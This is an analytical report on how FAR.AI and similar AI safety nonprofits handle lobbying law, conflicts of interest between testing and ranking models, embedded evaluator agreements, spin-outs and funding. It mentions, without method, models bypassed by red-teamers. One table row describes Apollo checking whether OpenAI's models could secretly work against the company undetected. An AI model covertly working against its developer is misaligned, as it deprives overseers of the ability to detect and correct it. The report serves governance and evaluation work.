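A charity's research can count as lobbying if the charity later uses it to lobby. Suppose a charity spends $300,000 on a study supporting a particular bill, then sends it to thousands of people with a request to write to Congress. The cost of the study may count as grassroots lobbying if the charity paid it within the previous six months. The charity can avoid this by first distributing the study widely without the request, as it would any other research. A technical paper that takes no view on any bill doesn't raise this problem.

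Other laws use broader definitions of lobbying. The federal law on registering lobbyists, for example, also covers some contacts with senior officials in the executive branch, so an organisation may have to register for work that it doesn't report as lobbying on its tax return.

### How much a charity may spend

By default, a 501(c)(3) charity may not make lobbying a "substantial part" of its activities. "Substantial" has no numerical definition, so the IRS considers all the circumstances, including the time volunteers give. A charity that lobbies too much in a single year can lose its tax exemption.

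Most charities can replace this rule with a spending limit by filing a short form, Form 5768. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, the limit is 20% of the first $500,000 of a charity's annual spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, capped at $1 million in total. Annual spending here means money spent on the charity's purposes, including lobbying but excluding some fundraising costs.

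A charity that spends $5 million a year has a lobbying allowance of $400,000. The first $1.5 million of spending gives $225,000, and the other $3.5 million adds 5%, or $175,000. The allowance reaches its maximum of $1 million ($225,000 + $775,000) when spending reaches $17 million. No more than a quarter of the allowance may go on grassroots lobbying.

| Annual spending | Limit on all lobbying | Limit on grassroots lobbying | All lobbying as a share of spending |
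|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $175,000 | $43,750 | 17.5% |
| $5 million | $400,000 | $100,000 | 8% |
| $12 million | $750,000 | $187,500 | 6.3% |
| $17 million | $1 million | $250,000 | 5.9% |
| $50 million | $1 million | $250,000 | 2% |

A charity that exceeds a limit pays a 25% tax on the excess. If the $5 million charity spent $480,000 on lobbying, it would owe $20,000. It would lose its exemption only if its spending averaged more than 150% of a limit over four years, which is $600,000 for all lobbying or $150,000 for grassroots lobbying.

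The spending test usually suits a technical organisation better than the default rule. It is predictable, an organisation is unlikely to lose its tax exemption for exceeding the limit in a single year, and a researcher who volunteers time to call a senator's office uses almost none of the allowance. At an assumed cost of $200,000 a person, including overheads, the $5 million charity could employ two full-time lobbyists but not pay for a large advertising campaign. An organisation that wants such a campaign needs a separate 501(c)(4), a kind of nonprofit that may lobby without these limits but can't offer donors a tax deduction. No 501(c)(3) may support or oppose a candidate for office.

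Charities in England and Wales have no percentage limit on campaigning. They may campaign for a change in the law if it serves their charitable purpose, but they can't exist only to campaign, and they can't support a political party. Extra rules apply before elections. In the EU, each member state has its own charity law. The EU's register of lobbyists covers attempts to influence how policy is carried out, as well as legislation, so suggesting rules to a regulator can count as lobbying in Brussels even when it would not for US tax purposes.

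### Technical organisations or policy specialists

Technical organisations can bring legislators evidence that they produced themselves. Pelrine could tell officials exactly what his team had asked Gemini to do and how often it complied, while a lobbyist repeating the finding would struggle to answer follow-up questions.

They can also help to write rules that work. When Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Governors have political reasons to call a bill vague, but legislators who want precise text do need someone to supply it, and companies are happy to do so. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line*, Anthropic gave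 technical assistance on SB 53, and Wiener's office would not say who had made particular changes to the bill.

California's experience also supports leaving lobbying to specialists. The sister organisation of a research nonprofit backed SB 1047, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but Governor Newsom still vetoed it for lack of evidence. The sponsors of SB 53 were Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, none of which runs a research laboratory. The bill's technical authority came from a report by the governor's own expert group. A research organisation could have contributed to that report without lobbying.

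Lobbying is also a skill. SB 1047's supporters won over the legislature and thousands of members of the public, but they did not settle the objections of the governor, who vetoed it. Good researchers are no better placed than anyone else to learn early what a governor will accept, and trying to find out takes months away from their research.

Taking a side on a bill can also damage an organisation's other work. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and their staff are among the people FAR.AI needs at its workshops. Kohler and Klaus (2024) observe in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that the bill exposed divisions within the AI community. If FAR.AI had sponsored the bill, some researchers might have stayed away from the workshops, and a company could have dismissed an unwelcome test result as part of a campaign.

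Most integrated organisations should do the policy work that depends on their own experiments and leave the rest to others. They can test models for regulators, answer questions, publish standards and check a bill's technical definitions, while a lobbying specialist persuades legislators to vote for it. They should do the lobbying themselves when a bill depends on something that only they understand, or when no capable specialist will take it on.

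### When a company hits back

Organisations that criticise a large developer may face legal costs. In 2025 OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its plan to change its corporate structure, and it used the case to demand documents from nonprofits that had criticised it. At least seven, including Encode and the Midas Project, said they had received subpoenas.

Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 for the CAIS Action Fund, was by then Encode's general counsel. He said a sheriff's deputy came to his home one evening with a subpoena for his private messages about SB 53 with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was a sponsor of that bill, which OpenAI was trying to influence. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

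OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a legal brief supporting part of Musk's case, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its opponents. Encode said Musk was not funding it. A company may reasonably ask whether its opponent in court is paying for apparently independent criticism, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI needed messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that the subpoenas didn't seem great.

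A subpoena can hurt a small nonprofit even if it has nothing to hide, because it has to pay a lawyer and search its files. Before it takes on a powerful company, it should have a lawyer it can call, insurance, and a rule about how long it keeps messages. Once a subpoena arrives, it must keep anything relevant.

Unlike Encode, an integrated organisation may also depend on the same company for early access to models, which the company can end without going to court or giving a reason. FAR.AI has published unflattering results about several developers and still works with them, so criticism alone doesn't always end a relationship. Campaigning for a law that would cost those developers money would be more likely to do so.

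### After the 2026 elections

State laws are still the main US rules written for frontier developers, and the federal government has tried to limit them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A court or Congress could override a state law that an organisation has spent years working on.

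Congress is now more likely to pass its own AI law because Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and demands for documents. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges strong AI legislation much more likely than before, but Trump could still veto it, and an override would need two thirds of each house.

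Any federal law will therefore probably need Republican support. An organisation that treats the result as a victory for its own side would find that support harder to win. It could also lose the trust of the federal agencies that test models, which still answer to Trump. This makes FAR.AI's choice of partners for its Washington conferences look more useful than it did in 2025.

New committee chairs will want technical witnesses for their hearings, and an organisation with test results can expect invitations. It should ask the committee to request technical advice in writing, so that the advice doesn't count towards the organisation's lobbying limit.

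## Managing conflicts of interest and splitting activities off

A researcher who testifies to Congress about AI models may work for an organisation that also tests those models for their developers, ranks them publicly and invites the developers' staff to its workshops. The organisation learns things from each activity that help with the others, but one activity can also give it a reason to do another less honestly. This is a conflict of interest, in which someone whose judgement others rely on stands to gain by judging one way rather than another.

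MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* starts from the principle that neither a conflict of interest nor the appearance of one implies wrongdoing, and MIT often lets researchers continue under conditions that limit the risk of bias. UKRI, a British research funder, gives similar advice in its *Declaration of interests guidance for assessors reviewers and panellists*, which tells reviewers to recognise and disclose a conflict, then eliminate or manage it. An integrated organisation has to deal with conflicts more often than a specialist, because some arise only when one organisation does several kinds of work.

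### Conflicts that come from combining activities

An organisation that tests a company's models in private and ranks them in public may go easy on the company to keep the contract or early access to new models. A company with a poor score may also feel that it has to hire the organisation to get a better one. Credit-rating agencies have a similar problem, because the companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings. If the organisation favoured its clients, their models would do better in its ranking than in other people's tests, or it would take longer to publish their flaws than other companies' flaws. Outsiders could look for both patterns if the organisation published a list of its clients and the date it reported each flaw.

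Private testing can distort a ranking even if the organisation doesn't favour its clients. If a client has spent weeks fixing the flaws an organisation found, its model will do well when the same organisation ranks it using similar attacks. The model is safer against those attacks, but its score will exaggerate how well it would resist attacks developed by others. A ranking should therefore include some attacks that no client has seen.

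Confidentiality also affects the public record, because a tester that signs non-disclosure agreements with some developers will tend to publish more about the rest, however fair it tries to be. In 2026 FAR.AI published separate reports on weak safeguards in three Chinese products: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Alibaba's programming tool Qoder and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. These reports don't show that FAR.AI singles out Chinese companies, since its leaderboard had left them out and two American models did badly on it.

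Advising a regulator creates a different conflict, because the adviser may recommend rules that its own services would satisfy. FAR.AI, which advises developers on safeguards for a fee, suggests in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that governments could require their suppliers to meet its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A rule is self-serving if it names one organisation's test when others are equally good, or if it requires work that very few organisations offer. FAR.AI has partly guarded against this by building its standard from defences that developers already use, so a company can comply without hiring anyone.

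Workshops depend on rivals being willing to attend. If the host campaigns against some of them, they may stay away, or the host may soften its campaign to keep them coming. Absences would be visible from the guest list. Softening is harder to detect, but a host that never published anything unwelcome about its regular guests would deserve suspicion. FAR.AI has so far avoided both problems. In February 2026 it reported that Gemini 3 Pro would attempt almost any harmful persuasion, and three weeks later eight people from Google DeepMind spoke at its London workshop. They had probably accepted before the results came out, so later workshops will be a better test.

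### What FAR.AI discloses about its own roles

FAR.AI both tests models for their developers and ranks them, and it can't remove this conflict of interest without changing its strategy, because both activities are part of its pipeline. The conflict is clearest with OpenAI, for which FAR.AI tested GPT-5 in 2025. A year later, FAR.AI's leaderboard listed GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the two models that withstood every attack. The other was Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, which had also worked with FAR.AI, on flaws in the safeguards of Claude Opus 4. By contrast, finding an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every area cost $58.

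There is no evidence that FAR.AI favoured either company. It ran the same attacks on all four models, and it had already publicly reported bypassing every real-time safeguard on GPT-5. It attributes the strongest results to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences, which is enough to explain them. But the announcement calls the leaderboard independent and doesn't mention FAR.AI's work for OpenAI. Gleave's biography at AI Frontiers does mention it, but few readers will look there. FAR.AI could solve this with little effort by listing, beside each score, any work it did for that developer in the past two years.

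FAR.AI has published a consulting policy, on a page headed *We are committed to transparency*, that deals with several of these risks:

- Revenue from for-profit AI developers, or from charities acting on their behalf, can't exceed 10% of FAR.AI's total revenue for the year.
- FAR.AI keeps the right to publish insights that reveal nothing confidential, and has turned down contracts that would have restricted this.
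- It may delay publication to prevent harm, for example until a developer has fixed a flaw, but not to protect a company from its competitors.
- It won't sign any agreement that would endanger its freedom to comment on publicly available models.

The last promise matters most for the leaderboard, which covers only public models. The policy is weaker on private work, where FAR.AI may sign non-disclosure agreements and give clients ownership of what it produces. FAR.AI says it often can't comment on its tests of unreleased models.

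FAR.AI also promises to disclose what fraction of its revenue comes from consulting for developers, but the page gives no figure. The latest tax return posted there covers 2024, before the GPT-5 tests. The cap allows significant payments. If FAR.AI's revenue were a hypothetical $15 million a year, developers could pay it up to $1.5 million.

Some industry money also reaches FAR.AI through the AI Safety Fund, which *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists among the organisation's principal supporters. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, supports the fund, and philanthropists have contributed to it too. FAR.AI doesn't break down the $30 million by donor, and its policy doesn't make clear whether the fund counts as a charity acting on behalf of developers. If it does, its grants fall under the 10% cap. Google is a founding member of the forum and its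 model did badly on the leaderboard, so the results show no sign of a favour in return.

FAR.AI works for the EU AI Office, and Gleave serves in a personal capacity on the AI Act's scientific panel, which advises the same office. The Act requires panel members to be independent of AI providers and to publish a declaration of interests, so FAR.AI's work for OpenAI is an obvious interest to declare. He could easily step aside when the panel discusses OpenAI or a project that FAR.AI hopes to win.

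Gleave is also on the board of METR, which refuses payment from the developers that FAR.AI charges. A board member doesn't normally write evaluations but helps choose the people who run the organisation. METR has some protection against leaks. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with rules that cover its relationships with AI companies, its policy work and its funding. METR also promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it can't remove.

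FAR.AI's transparency page has policies on bribery and whistleblowers but none on outside board seats. Open Philanthropy's rules could serve as a starting point. They separate "situational" conflicts, such as a grantee paying for one trip, from "relational" ones, which last as long as a relationship does. One of its examples of a relational conflict is a seat on the board of a company that Open Philanthropy pays for services. Jeff Kaufman found that many effective altruism charities had no public policy on conflicts, and argued that publishing one lets worried outsiders see which rules people should have followed. FAR.AI could publish a list of its leaders' outside roles and the decisions each leader abstains from.

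### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

A financial interest can cause a dispute if critics discover it before its owner has dealt with it, as happened with the AI security company Gray Swan. In July 2024, during the debate over California's SB 1047, the online publication Pirate Wires reported that Dan Hendrycks of CAIS had a stake in the company. CAIS's sister organisation, the CAIS Action Fund, was sponsoring the bill.

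Critics argued that Hendrycks stood to profit from a bill he was promoting. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to assess the models' dangers and hire independent auditors. Gray Swan sold tools for this kind of work.

Hendrycks replied that he did this work on principle. He gave up his shares, stayed on as an unpaid adviser and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to give up their own financial interests. His challenge had some merit, because investors in AI companies had much more money at stake than he did. He had also founded CAIS and organised its statement on extinction risk well before Gray Swan's launch. Gray Swan later won leading developers as customers without the law, so the bill mattered less to its business than the critics implied.

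No evidence has emerged that the stake influenced the bill, and Newsom didn't mention it in his veto message. But the critics had a fair point about the timing. Hendrycks gave up the shares after the story came out, which allowed his opponents to present the decision as an admission. He had handled his role as an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI better, taking a salary of one dollar and no shares, so there was much less to expose when Musk backed the bill.

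The case also shows a limit of legal separation. CAIS and the CAIS Action Fund are different organisations, but they share a name and Hendrycks was closely identified with both, so an accusation against the lobbying arm also reflected on the research.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, had a conflict of interest that lasted longer because a contract required secrecy. In November 2024 it introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems written by specialists. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with around 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed the same day that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

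Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this, or that OpenAI, unlike other developers, could see most of the problems and solutions. Critics worried that OpenAI might have trained its model on the answers, and that even if it hadn't, it could prepare for the test better than its competitors.

Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, accepted part of the criticism. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have insisted on telling its contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping a separate set that OpenAI couldn't see. TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who believed the score was genuine and OpenAI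 had no reason to lie about it. But he said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had finished its own evaluation.

The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This result doesn't prove cheating, because the public version was a different model from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably let its model use more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems. But it does show why a sponsor's score needs independent confirmation before people rely on it.

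Keeping OpenAI's funding secret did more damage than the funding itself. Good benchmarks are expensive, and a developer is an obvious source of funds. If Epoch had named its sponsor in November, mathematicians could have considered this before contributing, and readers could have treated the first score with more caution. An organisation in this position should refuse any clause that hides who is paying, and get promises about training data in writing.

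### Payment and access at METR

METR avoids the most direct conflict by refusing payment from the companies it assesses, but it still depends on them for access to their models. It has been unusually open about how this dependence affects its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that the four participating companies could withdraw silently at any point before they approved the release of their private information. They could also have details removed, and METR mentioned a removal only where it thought the removal mattered a great deal to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

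FAR.AI's leaderboard compares companies by name, which METR avoided. The two policies suit different kinds of evidence, because METR needed confidential information that only the companies could provide, whereas FAR.AI could test public models without anyone's permission. If an organisation wants both kinds of evidence, a company it has publicly embarrassed can refuse to share confidential information.

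The pilot still improved on earlier arrangements, because no company had the right to approve the public report. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's first tests for Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and calls for formal arrangements with guaranteed access.

### The terms for embedded assessors

In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR much stronger terms. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions within narrow categories. METR can publicly challenge those redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed.

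The assessors cannot see customer data or legally privileged documents. They generally cannot see the models' architecture either, because they may also work with competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic is willing to share architectural details when the stakes justify it. The team also works separately from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This separation is useful for any integrated organisation because it keeps a company's secrets from people who have other reasons to want them.

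Anthropic requires that its evaluators hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. However, those in the lowest of its three tiers need its approval to publish their findings. SecureBio, FAR.AI's partner in the EU project on weapons risks, is in that tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of Anthropic's risk report. It therefore needs Anthropic's permission to publish findings on a subject that it also studies for a regulator.

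OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but the terms vary and none of the agreements provides that much access. The table draws on reports by NDTV and Clubic, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and the terms quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

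| Developer and assessor | Scope | Main limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices; six people | No customer data or privileged documents, and usually no model architecture | Narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and go undetected; six people for four months | OpenAI selects the staff they can talk to and can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Redactions of confidential material, including evidence; special rules for what staff say |
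| OpenAI and METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed, though METR sets priorities within it | Redactions and requests for delay |
| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", which the parties haven't defined | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some |

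Under Apollo's rules, OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how each redaction affects its conclusions. But if an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The confirmation requirement protects OpenAI from rumours, but also gives the company a say over the evidence it would find hardest to anticipate.

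Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also said the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They knew the earlier Hugging Face investigation well but also had a personal dispute with the company.

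OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance. The claim about standards is only partly true. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions AEF-1, a standard on independence, access and transparency for outside evaluations in general. OpenAI could have started from that.

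The assessors also have conflicts of interest. Apollo has been helping OpenAI to improve its monitoring and will now judge whether OpenAI would detect a misbehaving model, so it will partly be judging its own advice. Goodfire will be working mainly for the researchers whose training runs it examines. It did turn down an offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information cited by Mowshowitz, which suggests that it values its independence. These conflicts don't show that the assessments will be lenient, but the published reports should disclose them. Mother Jones set a good example at the end of its article attacking the programme, where it disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

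Anthropic's terms are clearly better for the public than OpenAI's, mainly because METR can look into subjects that nobody listed in advance. METR has since published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Both companies still choose their assessors, though, and an assessor that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. A regulator or an independent fund could remove that pressure by choosing the assessors instead.

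### An older organisation that tests and campaigns

Consumer Reports, a US nonprofit, has combined product testing with campaigning since 1936. It publishes ratings of cars, appliances and other goods, and lobbies for consumer protection and safety laws. It anonymously buys the products it tests from ordinary shops, accepts no advertising, and forbids manufacturers from using its ratings in their own advertisements. Readers' subscriptions provide much of its income.

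These rules remove the manufacturers' influence, but the organisation's own campaigning could still shape its tests. In 1988 the organisation, then called Consumers Union, rated the Suzuki Samurai "not acceptable" because it tipped up during a sharp swerve, and pressed the government for a rollover safety standard. Suzuki sued in 1996, alleging that the testers had changed the course after the car got through the original one and that the organisation had used the story to raise money. Consumers Union defended the new course as a fair test of an emergency manoeuvre. The two sides settled in 2004 without any payment, and Consumers Union stood by its test. Its position would have been stronger if it had published the procedure before the first run.

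FAR.AI could copy much of this for its leaderboard. It can buy access to public models under an ordinary account, publish its scoring rules before each round and forbid developers to advertise their scores. Consumer Reports' approach doesn't help with private testing, because unreleased models aren't on sale. Epoch made nearly the opposite choice from Consumer Reports. Epoch AI's *Support us* rules out lobbying and taking positions on AI policy, but Epoch accepted a developer's money for its best-known benchmark, and its neutrality on policy did not protect it in the FrontierMath dispute.

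### How activities leave their parent

Some conflicts are too awkward to manage inside one organisation, and the remedy is to spin the activity out into an independent organisation. Fiscal sponsorship, under which FAR.AI began, makes this easier. The sponsoring charity accepts donations for the project, usually keeps 5% to 15% to cover administration, and remains legally responsible for how the project spends the rest. In the closest form of sponsorship, it also employs the project's staff.

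A founder can therefore start work quickly and find out whether anyone will fund the idea before registering a new charity. But the sponsor has the final say over the money, so the project isn't fully independent. FAR.AI has both had a sponsor and been one. It incorporated as a charity in October 2022 and later sponsored the Safe AI Forum, which became an independent nonprofit in May 2025.

The Safe AI Forum runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring leading scientists from China and the West together to agree on joint statements. It held three dialogues while it was part of FAR.AI. At the first, in October 2023, participants proposed a joint strategy for reducing AI risks. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, they called for red lines that AI development should not cross, and at the third, in Venice that September, they urged governments to prepare for AI emergencies.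 Participants included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

The separation has become more valuable since the forum left FAR.AI. A month later, Gleave used FAR.AI's Washington conference to argue for tracking chips, partly to stop smuggling into China. FAR.AI has also published reports on weak safeguards in Chinese models. Chinese scientists might reasonably hesitate to attend a diplomatic meeting hosted by the same organisation. The timing may be a coincidence. The separation also isn't complete, because Gleave sits on the forum's board.

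METR separated more cleanly from its parent, the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on AI alignment. METR announced its plan to leave in September 2023 and completed the move that December. The two groups had different needs because evaluation, unlike theoretical research, requires access to companies' secret models. As an independent organisation, METR could write its own rules on payment and confidentiality. It also received about $71 million in new funding commitments in the six months to August 2026.

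The CAIS Action Fund avoids the limits on a charity's lobbying, but the Gray Swan dispute showed that people still treat it and CAIS as one organisation. If CAIS wanted to protect its research from political quarrels, the Action Fund would need a different name, different leaders and a board without a majority of CAIS staff.

### When to split, and what it costs

Gleave has considered splitting FAR.AI. At the end of Gleave's interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz asked whether FAR.AI might become a private regulator, an organisation that inspects AI companies on behalf of the law. Gleave said this wasn't part of the main plan, but FAR.AI would be very interested if nobody else filled the gap. He expected that having to oversee people would reduce FAR.AI's power to bring them together and make recommendations, but thought this could be worth it. FAR.AI could also spin out either the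 oversight role or the activities that need more independence, such as its events.

He said this in September 2025, before FAR.AI had a public leaderboard or a contract to help the EU AI Office judge models. FAR.AI still can't order a company to do anything, but its findings can now contribute to a binding decision. The most important test for splitting off an activity is whether it has gained this kind of influence. For example, if a government made meeting the Minimal Standard a condition of public contracts, the body that decides which companies meet it shouldn't also sell them advice on how to do so.

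Before that point, a cheaper remedy may be enough. FAR.AI could test models free of charge for any developer on its leaderboard, as METR does. The cap on developers' payments means this would cost it at most a tenth of its revenue. FAR.AI charges companies so that donors don't subsidise them. That aim is reasonable, but FAR.AI could also meet it by asking the companies to pay an unrelated charity. Free testing would still leave FAR.AI dependent on developers for access, whereas an independent leaderboard would need no private access.

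The choice between giving up developers' fees and splitting off the leaderboard depends partly on what share of FAR.AI's revenue comes from those fees, which FAR.AI hasn't published. Suppose, using invented figures, that an independent leaderboard would need an extra $450,000 a year for a director, an accountant, a lawyer and an audit, and that FAR.AI's revenue is $15 million. Giving up the fees would then be cheaper than a split only if they make up less than 3% of revenue.

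Splitting an activity off also means losing knowledge. The people who attack unreleased models for OpenAI learn which defences work, and this helps them design a better ranking even under a confidentiality agreement. An independent team would have to learn it elsewhere, which brings back the failed hand-offs that FAR.AI exists to prevent. Events would be easier to spin out, because booking a venue and choosing speakers depend very little on unpublished research, but FAR.AI would then have less control over which of its early ideas other researchers take up.

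A split is worth making only if the new organisation can survive on its own. It should have a leader who wants the job, at least a year's funding from donors other than the parent, and a board that the parent can't control. It also has to be free to publish bad results about the parent or its clients. If FAR.AI split off its leaderboard, the new organisation could demonstrate this freedom early by inviting another team to attack the models that FAR.AI had tested for OpenAI.

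## Funding the work and measuring its results

FAR.AI spent $8.6 million in 2024, about three times as much as the year before, and took in $24.3 million. These figures come from FAR.AI's 2024 tax return, as published by Siviq, a website of US nonprofit data. Almost all the income came from donations and grants, and much of it was tied to particular purposes and not yet spent.

| What FAR.AI spent money on in 2024 | Amount | Share |
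|---|---|---|
| Research | $2.96 million | 34% |
| Events and workshops | $1.96 million | 23% |
| Grants to outside researchers | $1.46 million | 17% |
| Shared office in Berkeley | $1.14 million | 13% |
| Management and administration | $1.09 million | 13% |

Field-building (events, grants and the office) took 53% of the money, well ahead of FAR.AI's own research. The return has no separate lines for adoption or policy. It lists attacks on frontier models under research and meetings with policymakers under events, so a donor can't tell how much adoption and policy cost. FAR.AI reported no lobbying. It also reported spending nothing on fundraising, probably because it classifies the staff time spent on grant applications under another heading.

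METR, which specialises in testing models, spent almost as much that year, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. The table also includes the CAIS Action Fund, with figures from Siviq.

| 2024 | FAR.AI | METR | CAIS Action Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | All four | Mainly testing | Policy and lobbying |
| Revenue | $24.3 million | $13.6 million | $3.6 million |
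| Spending | $8.6 million | $8.2 million | $2.4 million |
| Net assets at year-end | $22.5 million | $5.4 million | $1.8 million |

An integrated organisation therefore needn't cost more than a specialist, but it has less to spend on each activity. FAR.AI's research budget was about a third of METR's total spending. METR also paid several technical staff more than $200,000, while FAR.AI's two best-paid researchers earned a little over $140,000. To match METR's pay for 30 researchers, FAR.AI would need roughly another $2.4 million a year.

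### Who pays

In 2025 FAR.AI secured commitments of more than $30 million. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, CSET and the AI Safety Fund. The money is meant to expand the research team from 15 to 30 or more within a year and to increase the Alignment Workshops from two a year to three. If total spending doubled from its 2024 level along with the research team, $30 million would last about 21 months.

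One funder, Coefficient, gave most of the money, though the announcement describes the funders as diverse. Longterm Wiki, an online database, lists a $29 million grant from Coefficient in September 2025 for safety research and field-building. Coefficient had already recommended $6.65 million for events that April. The two grants total $35.7 million, which is more than the announced minimum, so Coefficient's exact share depends on how much the others gave. It would be 88% if they gave $5 million between them and 78% if they gave $10 million.

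Older tax records obscure this concentration. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc* lists $31.5 million in grants from 14 funders between 2022 and 2025. The largest funder, National Philanthropic Trust, manages money for other donors and pays out the grants they recommend. One of its payments, $14,420,253, is exactly the sum of two Coefficient grants: $12 million for FAR.AI's grantmaking and $2,420,253 recorded by Good Ventures for communications and outreach. At least one payment from the second-largest funder, Silicon Valley Community Foundation, also matches a Coefficient grant. Coefficient's share of the total is about 52% if only the matching payments are counted, and about 85% if everything from the community foundation is included.

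CAIS has a similar main funder. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* records $13.0 million in grants to CAIS in 2023 and 2024. Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Coefficient's recommendation, gave 71% of this, and OpenAI's nonprofit gave 3%.

### What could go wrong with the money

If Coefficient did not renew its funding, FAR.AI would have little time to replace it. FAR.AI had $7.7 million in unrestricted reserves at the end of 2024. If those reserves are unchanged and it now spends $17 million a year, 80% of it from Coefficient, they would cover the gap for less than seven months after Coefficient's existing grants ran out. Few other funders could give as much. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's entire 2026 round is worth $20–40 million, while Coefficient's September 2025 grant alone was $29 million.

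Coefficient also supports specialists, including GovAI. If Coefficient stopped funding AI safety altogether, FAR.AI would have to drop some of its work while the organisations best placed to take it over were making cuts too.

Most of FAR.AI's money is restricted to specific purposes. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* records an unrestricted grant of $2.16 million over three years, or $720,000 a year, about 8% of what FAR.AI spent in 2024. An integrated organisation needs unrestricted money more than a specialist does, because it may have to move people from one stage to the next when a method is ready.

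The later stages have been the hardest to fund. Just after raising its $30 million, FAR.AI wrote in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that its existing donors did not cover key parts of its work on technical governance, persuasion and attacking models' safeguards. It had room for another $4 million a year in those areas. These areas make up much of its adoption and incentives work, so its donors were mainly paying for the earlier half of the pipeline. The gap has probably narrowed since, because FAR.AI has announced its governance team and won the EU contract on weapons risks.

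Donors fund policy work, but often at specialist organisations. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) gave GovAI about $3.4 million in February 2025 and lists $2.3 million for advocacy by Global Shield, a group concerned with global catastrophes. *Request for Proposals*, a call for AI governance projects, typically offers $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. This would pay for a small policy team, but one that needs several years to earn officials' trust could lose its funding halfway through.

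When one department loses its funding, the others have to cover its share of the organisation's common costs. If FAR.AI had dropped its events in 2024 and kept the same managers and accountants, administration would have risen from 13% of spending to 16%. That increase is manageable, but the problem would become serious if two or three departments lost their funding together. Grants can cover some of these costs. The $6.65 million from Good Ventures, for example, includes the staff and operational costs of running events.

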